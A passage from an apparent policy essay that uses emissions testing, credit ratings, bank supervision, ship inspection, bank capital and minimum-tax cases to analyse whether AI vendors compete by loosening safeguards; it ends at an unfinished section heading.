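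The three waivers covered California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, its requirement that makers of medium and heavy trucks sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavier engines. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the Act, concluded that the waivers weren't rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Congress voted to repeal them anyway, and President Trump signed the repeals on 12 June 2025.

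Besides cancelling three waivers, the repeals might keep a later president from restoring California's power without Congress. Under the Act, an agency can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" as one Congress has rejected unless Congress passes a new law.

California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing. They argue that the EPA relabelled the waivers as a pretext and that the repeals violate the separation of powers (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). The district court heard the government's motion to dismiss on 19 February 2026 (Oregon Department of Justice, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*). In July an appeals court held that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers had a right to join the case.

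The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, one of them from 2009. On 2 September, Judge Howell called the agency's conduct "gamesmanship" and ordered it to undo the submission as far as it could. The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators then asked the appeals court to overturn the order, Shepardson reported on 4 November (2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers. The suit over the 2025 repeals was still pending, so those repeals remained in force.

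Carmakers' behaviour shows how much the legal threat mattered. When the first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the state to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner models, and demand for electric cars was growing. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

In 2025, by contrast, Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from California's rules. Truck makers that had promised in 2023 to follow California's standards sued the state's air regulator, and in October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of the injunction they wanted (*Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board*, 2025). The comparison between the two episodes is imperfect, since the later rules demanded much more and involved different companies. But a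 company has less reason to keep to a strict standard voluntarily if it doubts that the standard will return.

### Why a strict AI rule may stay local

A vendor that sells in a strict market and a lax one can offer the strict version everywhere or make two. Suppose it sells n units in the lax market, the strict version costs it an extra c on each of them, and a second version costs F to develop and maintain. It saves money by selling only the strict version if

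n × c < F.

The figures below are invented, but they show why the answer may differ between cars and AI models.

| | Cost of selling the strict version everywhere (n × c) | Cost of a second version (F) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 million cars × $100 = $200 million | $300 million for engineering, testing and separate production | One strict version |
| Tunable model | 500 customers × $10,000 in lost profit = $5 million | $200,000 for another adapter and filter setting | A strict version and a lax one |

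Customisation keeps F low because a vendor can run one base model with a different adapter for each customer. Filters are even easier to vary, because the vendor can choose a setting when a request arrives, whereas a carmaker has to decide what to install before the car leaves the factory.

Vendors already vary safeguards by customer, as Microsoft does with its filters and Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and they could also vary them by country. If one country required strict fraud filters, a vendor could apply them to banks there and leave its settings unchanged elsewhere.

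The example of the German carmakers suggests that a strict rule could still spread through politics. A vendor that has built good filters for one market might want other governments to require them too, especially if its rivals have none. But it has less reason to lobby if it can keep selling both the strict and lax versions and makes more money from the lax one abroad.

A vendor trains its base model once for all its customers. Training a second large model is expensive, so F is high for any rule that changes that training. If one big market required vendors to leave detailed instructions for making weapons out of the training data, customers everywhere would probably get a model trained without them. The European Union's AI law could affect customers elsewhere in this way, because its rules for general-purpose models cover those sold in Europe even if the vendor trained them in another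 country. A rule that covered only training inside Europe would work more like a factory rule, since vendors could avoid it by training elsewhere.

This reply is right about the most expensive stage of training, but it applies to fewer safeguards than it seems to. Vendors usually add refusals later and at much lower cost, so they can make several versions of a model from the same starting point, as Amazon's Nova Forge customers already can. Even if every customer begins with the same strict model, tuning can weaken its refusals. Gaps in the model's knowledge should last longer, because a customer has to find the missing material and train the model on it to fill them.

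The shared base model can also spread low standards. If a vendor in a lax country releases open weights, people in strict countries can download them. California can refuse to register a new car that fails its standards, but people don't have to register a model before using it, even for fraud such as phishing emails.

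## Markets where the customer chooses the inspector

A state that limits car exhaust needs someone to test the cars. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 American states that leave testing to competing private firms and 11 that run their own test sites. Where private firms do the testing, drivers choose the garage, and the garage earns more if they come back. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

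AI vendors are more like those garages than like a state that competes for charters or factories. Garages and vendors get their revenue from customers and decide how strict to be with them, while a state also answers to voters. The same problem arises when a company pays for its own credit rating, a bank chooses its supervisor or a factory hires its pollution auditor.

### Emissions tests in New York

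*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. Most also repaired cars, which paid far better. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed an estimated $2,200 of service and repairs a year, about half of it gross profit for the garage. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

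Cheating was fairly easy. The test reads a computer in the car that records faults in the emissions controls. A mechanic can erase those records just before the test, but the computer then needs some driving to complete its checks again. New York let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two checks incomplete but allowed only one on newer cars, so erasing the records worked better on the older ones.

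To measure competition, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. Stations had an average of 1.6 such rivals, and nearly half had none. They then compared cars of the same make, model and age, with similar mileage, in the same area. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The effect grew with each rival up to about the sixth, though each added less than the one before.

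To test whether stations in crowded areas were simply learning tricks from one another, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that organizations such as police departments and universities ran for their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had more effect on older cars, whose results were easier to fake, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. It's hard to explain all three results except by fear of losing customers.

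New stations were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, newcomers also gain customers through looser safety limits, but they can do so because they face less scrutiny. Among garages, another possible reason is that a new business has few loyal customers and may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

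Competition from garages within two blocks probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates that fraud let through 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York. But even a garage with no rival within two blocks has rivals a mile away, so the study can't show how strict garages would be if drivers couldn't choose among them.

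All this leniency was illegal. In 2010, New York made nearly 7,000 checks on stations, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. An AI vendor that loosens a default usually breaks no law, so it risks less by being lenient. But it can also cut its prices to win customers, which a New York garage couldn't do with its tests, so it has less need to compete on leniency.

Competition doesn't make every business behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) describes a study in which firms under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. The difference may arise because injured workers cost their employer money, while a stranger's asthma costs a garage nothing. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.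 A vendor that sells only to hospitals, for example, may not need to match the loosest filters on the market.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors can read it for free. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when agencies began charging borrowers instead, around the time that cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. In 2008 the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most deals, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Borrowers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply.

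S&P and Moody's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used this difference to see how S&P and Moody's responded (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011).

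The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies rated about one company in five one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate falls to one in nine after allowing for each company's finances and fixed traits. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

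The ratings also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn compared companies that S&P rated as speculative with those it rated as investment grade, meaning relatively safe. The speculative companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Investors can correct for ratings they know are all one step too generous, but that correction doesn't help if the ratings separate risky companies from safe ones less well.

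Companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the problem seems to lie with the ratings, not with defaults that were harder to predict. Borrowers also couldn't hide a bad rating from S&P or Moody's, because both agencies rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition most likely weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, because a good reputation would now bring less future profit.

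Other researchers dispute the rise in ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Results for government debt are mixed too. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself appears to have used lenient ratings to win business, though pressure from regulators reduced its incentive to do so.

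### When reputation keeps inspectors honest

Rating agencies have long said that their good name matters more to them than any one fee. This is a reasonable argument, because an agency that nobody trusts has nothing to sell. Suppose a lenient verdict earns an inspector g today, users discover the leniency with probability q, and discovery costs the inspector V in future profits. Honesty pays if

g < q × V.

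In a hypothetical case, an agency earns $200,000 from leniency but has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would ruin its reputation and cost it $3 million. The expected loss is $300,000, so the agency stays honest. If a new rival halves the profits the agency can expect from a good reputation, the expected loss falls to $150,000 and leniency becomes profitable.

Competition can also strengthen reputation, since users can't punish a bad inspector if there is no alternative. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurers' ratings improved when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They cite another in which more competition had positive effects among stock analysts. These analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was wrong, and their pay comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. By contrast, a bond may take ten or twenty years to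 mature, and the borrower pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best with a modest amount of competition.

For an AI vendor, q is high for faults that the bank would notice in its own work and low for weakened refusals, whose victims can seldom tell which model was used. In the two-vendor game, q × V is the reputation part of L, the cost of loosening. Reputation should therefore protect the bank much more than it protects strangers, unless journalists or researchers trace the harm to the vendor.

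### Banks that can change supervisor

Public bodies can face the same temptation if the businesses they inspect can leave. An American bank may hold a national charter, which puts it under the Comptroller of the Currency, or a state charter, which puts it under a state agency and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank that dislikes its supervisor can apply for a different charter. The Comptroller and the state agencies depend largely on fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

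In October 1974, after the two largest bank failures in American history to that point, Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns told a convention of bankers that the regulatory system fostered what "has sometimes been called 'competition in laxity'" (Burns 1974, *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*). He said that the agencies competed "sometimes to relax constraints, sometimes to delay corrective measures", and that banks played them off against one another. Burns allowed that this rivalry may once have been useful, because it loosened some overcautious rules dating from the Great Depression. But he saw no need for banks to remain free to choose their regulators, and he leaned towards a substantial reorganisation. The Federal Reserve was one of the competing agencies, so it may have hoped to gain from the change.

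Governments later tried to limit similar rivalry between countries through international rules on bank capital, but American banks could still choose their charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched its bank from a national charter to a thrift charter, the kind held by savings banks that mainly make home loans. This moved the bank from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble over its mortgages that it agreed to be bought by Bank of America. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the thrift office.

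Countrywide is a vivid example of a lender choosing its supervisor, but it is weak evidence about the effects of that choice because it had made many of its bad loans before the switch. Comparing banks that switch with banks that stay has a similar problem, because a bank may switch when it is already heading for trouble.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation that the banks didn't control. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, exams come every 12 or 18 months, and the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Examiners score each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Since both kinds of examiner inspect the same bank, a consistent difference between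 their scores must come mostly from the examiners.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's score about twice as often as state examiners did. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues noted that banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks when federal examiners were in charge. The examination schedule doesn't determine when loans go bad, so federal examiners were presumably making banks admit losses that state examiners had let pass. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The gap between federal and state examiners also helped to predict which banks would later get into severe trouble, so it is hard to argue that state examiners were merely less fussy.

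It is less clear why the states were lenient. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the abstract of their 2013 version, they instead cite state regulators' concern for the local economy and differences in staff and funding. They found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. None of this shows that states were lenient to keep banks from leaving. But whatever the reason for the leniency, if banks can choose a lenient supervisor, those that most need strict supervision can avoid some of it.

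### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

If inspectors are lenient because the customer chooses and pays them, they should become stricter when the customer no longer does either. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

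Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. An auditor known for leniency could expect more work, and one who had already agreed on the result could save money by not testing.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

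- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

They also sent engineers to check the auditors' reports at some of the factories under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false reports put pollution just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

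| | Factory hires and pays the auditor | Assigned auditor, common pool and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passes over engineers' passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories they had been assigned to than at factories that had chosen them, so the reform did not work simply by recruiting more honest people.

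About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories in the reformed group polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings affect the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

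That pattern fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate inspection does little unless someone acts on it, so the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, the only ones with much to fear from an honest report.

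Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, though, which suggests the bonuses helped. The changes also depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still misreport, and with checks alone they would still want a reputation for leniency. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the engineers started to collude with the auditors.

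### Four features that predict leniency

Inspectors in these markets tend to be lenient when the customer chooses them, when the customer pays them, when outsiders can't easily see how strict they are, and when the harm falls on someone else.

| Market | Does the customer choose? | Does the customer pay? | Is strictness hidden? | Who else is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Yes | Yes, mostly through repairs | Yes | People who breathe the exhaust |
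| Corporate credit ratings | Partly, as S&P and Moody's rate almost every bond anyway | Yes | Yes, often for years | Investors |
| American bank supervision | Yes, by changing charter | Yes, through fees to the Comptroller or the state | Yes, as scores are confidential | Other banks, through the deposit insurance fund, and sometimes taxpayers |
| Gujarat audits before the reform | Yes | Yes | Yes | People near the factories |
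| Tunable AI models | Yes, though switching may mean repeating the tuning | Yes | Partly, as settings are often public but monitoring and tuned refusals are not | Fraud victims, authors and others |

All four features apply to vendors of tunable models when a safeguard protects strangers and outsiders can't observe it, as with monitoring for fraud. A published filter setting is easier to see, so journalists and careful customers can object if a vendor loosens it. Training against bad advice mainly protects the bank, so it largely lacks the fourth feature.

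AI vendors most resemble garages in how they profit from leniency. A garage earns little from the test and much more from the repairs that follow, and a vendor earns its money from the model and includes the safeguards for free. But drivers come to a garage for a pass, which a lenient test gives them, while few fine-tuning customers seem to come for a looser filter. Vendors are probably less tempted than garages to be lenient in the average sale, and most tempted with customers whose work often triggers refusals.

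The Gujarat reform wouldn't work on AI vendors themselves, because nobody can assign banks to vendors at random. It could apply to third-party checks of the vendors' models, which would have the same flaw as the old audits if each vendor chose and paid its own checker.

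## Agreements that were meant to stop standards falling

A shipowner can choose which country's rules apply to a ship by paying a fee to register it in that country and flying its flag. That country, the flag state, is then responsible for the ship's safety and the crew's working conditions. A country that checks less can attract more ships, and if one of them spills oil, it will probably reach another country's coast.

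Governments have agreed on minimum standards to counter similar pressure to lower them in shipping, banking and company tax, and companies have tried the same in chemicals and nuclear power. Members can still gain by cheating, so an agreement needs a way to catch cheats and make them lose more than they gain.

### Ships: ports that inspect whatever the flag

After the Second World War, shipowners moved their ships' registration to small states such as Panama, Liberia and Honduras, which accepted foreign-owned ships and offered low taxes and light rules. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that they now cover more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity.

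Lawyers first tried to restrict registration itself. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments never agreed on what the term meant. In 1999 an international tribunal ruled that countries couldn't challenge a ship's registration for lacking such a link.

European governments found that their control of ports was a better tool. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo. Four years later, 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which each inspects visiting ships whatever their flag. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although the others suspended Russia in May 2022. The minimum standards come from international conventions on safety, pollution and crew conditions. Members apply them even to ships from countries that never ratified the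 conventions, so a flag state can't exempt its ships by not ratifying.

#### How inspectors choose ships and rank flags

Members can't inspect every ship on every visit, so they concentrate on the ships most likely to break the rules. *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), the British government's guide to the system, explains that a daily calculation gives each ship a risk profile. The calculation uses its type, age and flag, the records of its operator and the organisation that certified it, and its own defects and detentions over the past 36 months. Inspectors visit a high-risk ship after six months, a standard one after 12 and a low-risk one after 36.

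An inspector who finds a clearly hazardous defect detains the ship until the owner fixes the defect, or lets the ship sail to a repair yard under conditions. Delay is expensive for an owner with cargo to deliver.

The members also rank flags by how often they detain each flag's ships. They treat 7% as the acceptable detention rate and allow for luck. For a flag with N inspections over three years, the two limits are

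0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. Comoros had 254 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of about 25 and 11. Inspectors detained its ships 59 times, so it is on the black list. The margin keeps a small flag off the black list if it has just had a few unlucky inspections.

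The rates below come from adding up the inspections and detentions in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| List | Flags | Inspections that led to detention, 2023–2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 3.2% | Denmark, Liberia, Marshall Islands, Panama |
| Grey | 19 | 6.0% | India, South Korea, Lebanon |
| Black | 10 | 16.4% | Comoros, Tanzania, Cameroon |

A ship can have a low-risk profile only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency. Owners want fewer inspections, so a good record helps a registry sell its flag, and accepting too many bad ships makes the flag less attractive to the owners of good ones.

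Members ban ships that they detain repeatedly. In 2025 they made 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and imposed 19 bans. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least 12. A third can end after 24 months, but only if the ship has left the grey and black lists and its operator has a strong record. Otherwise the ban becomes permanent. Any ban that follows a further detention is also permanent.

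A ship stays banned even if its flag or owner changes. Otherwise, an owner could escape the ban by registering the ship elsewhere. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* used six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels and found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change both their flag and the society that certifies them.

#### A race to the middle

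DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) concluded that states compete for the middle ground instead of the bottom. Lax rules save shipowners money, but the saving shrinks if ports, unions and other groups act together against low-standard ships. This put pressure on open registries to raise their standards. Traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registers with lighter rules, to keep owners from leaving.

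Current detention records fit this account. Inspectors detained Marshall Islands ships in 3.2% of inspections and Liberian ships in 4.4%, compared with 2.7% for British ships. Panama's rate was higher, at 5.9%, but still low enough for the white list. Because inspectors visit risky ships more often, these figures are more useful for comparing flags than for judging the average ship at sea.

There is also some evidence that inspections prevent accidents. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) used data on more than half a million ship arrivals to estimate average savings of $70,000 to $190,000 across five types of ship. The medians were only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections account for much of the benefit. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) found a measurable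 effect on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones.

Standards may have slipped recently. The share of inspections that led to detention rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025, and Paris MoU couldn't trace the increase to any particular kind of defect. In the Asia-Pacific region, which a sister agreement covers, the detention rate fell in 2025 even though inspectors made a record 35,546 visits, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

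#### Tankers that don't need the ports

Port inspection gives members no power over a ship that never enters their ports. In late 2022, Western governments barred their companies from helping to carry Russian crude oil sold above a set price. Since then, a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers has grown up to carry oil outside those rules. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate of about 600 tankers, or roughly 17% of the world's tanker fleet. A tanker can load in a Russian port and sail past Denmark, France and Britain to a buyer in Asia without calling at a port in any of those countries. Coastal states have few powers over a passing foreign ship, because international law leaves most enforcement to the flag state.

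Western governments then pressured the flag registries. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel from their registries, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. These registries have other customers and need the goodwill of the countries where those customers trade.

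Many of the tankers' operators responded by flying false flags, those of countries that had never registered the ships. Some fraudsters run websites that imitate real registries, and some ships claim the flags of countries that have no international registry. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 falsely flagged ships of all kinds by late November 2026, up from 529 in April. A false flag also voids a ship's insurance, according to CREA's *Flags of inconvenience*, so taxpayers in coastal countries may have to pay for a spill.

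But a ship flying a false flag is legally stateless, and a warship may board a ship on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the ship is stateless. On 1 December 2026, a European Union naval force boarded the sanctioned tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. Detentions had already cut the number of shadow vessels under false flags from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, by CREA's count.

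Many of these tankers moved to Russia's own registry, which grew from 280 vessels to 382 in 18 months. Of the ships that joined, 87% were already under sanctions. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a fallback, since Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from the fleet. The Russian flag gives the tankers legal protection but doesn't make them safer. The Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month after an explosion on board in March 2026, and Russia sent nobody to salvage it.

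The Paris members still exclude bad ships from their own ports, and most of the world's trade depends on ports like theirs. But the worst operators can leave the inspected market if a large enough country will trade with them and protect them, as the shadow fleet has done.

### Banks: the 8% rule

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and investors. The rest is capital, which comes largely from shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with little capital can often lend more cheaply, but depositors, other banks or taxpayers may have to cover its losses if it fails.

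In the 1980s, American politicians wanted banks to hold more capital after Latin American governments had stopped repaying their loans. American bankers objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, particularly Japanese banks with thinner capital. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from 12 rich countries, agreed on a common floor:

capital ≥ 8% × total of (each asset × its risk weight).

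Suppose a bank holds $100 million each in bonds from a rich country's government, home mortgages and loans to companies, which have weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. The weighted total is 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million, so the bank needs $12 million in capital. At least half of that has to be the safest kind, mainly shareholders' equity.

#### Who gained from the accord

The usual account is that the accord solved a problem like the one in the two-vendor game. Each country wanted safer banks, but none wanted to act alone and lose business to the others.

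Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that domestic politics explains the accord better. American politicians had to satisfy voters who wanted stricter rules and bankers who didn't want to bear the cost. A rule that also bound Japanese banks would shift some of that cost abroad. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard and made clear that foreign banks in New York and London might have to meet it. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial power to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

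The threat is consistent with both accounts, because a country that profits from undercutting others will resist a floor even if the floor makes the world's banks safer. It's also unclear whether the Japanese banks lost. John Wagster reported in 1996 that their shareholders gained about 32% over the announcements that led to the accord. Japan had won the right to count part of the unrealised gains on its banks' shareholdings as capital, which made the floor easier to meet until the Tokyo stock market crashed. Both accounts agree that Japan's banks needed access to New York and London, and that the governments that controlled those markets could make them accept a floor.

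#### Keeping the ratio and moving the risk

Banks did respond, and the average capital ratio among large banks in the main signatory countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. However, banks could raise the ratio without becoming much safer, because a loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to an excellent one. They therefore had reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones, which paid more interest.

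Banks could also use credit lines to reduce their capital requirements, because the 1988 rule required no capital for a promise to lend for less than a year. A bank could move $100 million of company loans into a separate vehicle that borrowed from investors to pay for them, and promise to lend to the vehicle if those investors withdrew. The bank's capital requirement for those loans then fell from $8 million to zero. When investors withdrew in 2007, the losses fell largely on the banks that had made such promises. Some regulators had begun to require capital for these credit lines by then, but still far less than 8%.

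The Basel Committee revised the rules several times. From 2004 it let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, which gave them a new way to lower their requirements. Standards agreed in 2017 limit this. If the standard method gives a weighted total of $100 billion and a bank's models give $50 billion, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion.

The Committee has no power to enforce any of this. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own banks, possibly as leniently as American state examiners treated local ones. The Committee does review how closely national rules match the standards. In 2014 it judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", which embarrassed the EU but brought no other penalty.

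#### The American revision of 2026

The United States has spent years trying to implement the 2017 standards. Its regulators proposed a strict version in 2023, which banks fought hard. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that regulators tried again in March 2026, with proposals for banks of all sizes. The new package formally rescinds the 2023 version, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

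The proposals would lower requirements overall. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, these and other recent rules would together cut required core capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* puts the reduction for the largest American banks at close to $60 billion. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise" and said the United States could have adopted the Basel reforms without materially weakening its rules.

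Some of the cuts lower requirements that had been stricter than Basel's, so they don't breach the international floor, but they show that a floor does little to protect standards above it. Other countries have reacted as the race argument predicts. In 2025 Britain delayed its version of the 2017 standards until January 2027, saying that it wanted to see what the United States would do, and the EU postponed its rules on trading risk for similar reasons. The United States had the opposite effect in 1987, when it used its market to push other countries' standards up.

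### Company tax: a floor that other countries can collect

Countries compete for investment with low taxes as well as light rules. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski set out the basic model in 1986. A country pays for public services by taxing capital at rate t, and the amount of capital, k, falls as t rises. Its revenue is R = tk, so a small increase in the rate changes revenue by

k + t × (change in k).

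When a country raises its tax on capital, some capital leaves. Suppose a country has $1,000 million of capital and raises its rate from 20% to 21%. If no capital left, it would collect another $10 million. If $30 million leaves, it collects 21% of $970 million, or $203.7 million, so it gains only $3.7 million. Other countries can now tax the $30 million, but the first country's government ignores their gain. Every government reasons this way, so each sets its tax too low and provides fewer services than its residents would choose if all countries changed their rates together.

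The towns in Oates and Schwab's model avoided this problem because they didn't need the tax on capital. Other economists welcome tax competition because they think governments waste money and will waste less if companies can leave. If they are right, a minimum tax also protects wasteful spending.

The average headline company tax rate fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2021 across the countries tracked by the OECD, a club of mostly rich nations. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

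#### Why a haven gains little by undercharging

The minimum applies in each country where a group operates. Suppose a German group has a subsidiary in a tax haven that earns $100 million and pays 5% tax. The rules exempt a return on real activity, calculated from wages and physical assets, which comes to $20 million in this case. The top-up is the missing 10% of the other $80 million, or $8 million. The agreement sets an order for collecting it:

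1. The haven can collect the top-up itself.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, which here is Germany.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the top-up, according to the staff and assets that the group has in each.

The haven can still charge 5%, but the group will pay the $8 million to one government or another. If the haven doesn't collect it, the haven gives up revenue without saving the group any tax. The agreement doesn't need every country to join, as long as the rules apply in enough of the countries where large groups have their parent companies or operations. Tax offices can also find much of the information they need in the group's own accounts and returns.

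Several low-tax places changed their laws quickly. Bermuda, which had no company tax, introduced one at 15% for large multinational groups from 2025, and Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man adopted similar taxes. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on havens. The average headline rate has also been stable since 2021, but that is weaker evidence because the stability began before countries applied the minimum.

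Governments can still compete by handing money back. Suppose a country taxes a $100 million profit at 15% and then gives the company a $10 million credit. If the credit reduced the tax, the company's rate would be 5%. But if the government promises to pay any unused credit in cash within four years, the rules count the credit as income, and the rate becomes 15 ÷ 110, or 13.6%. The top-up is then at most about $1.5 million. Revesz had warned of the same kind of substitution with pollution rules.

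#### The exemption for American groups

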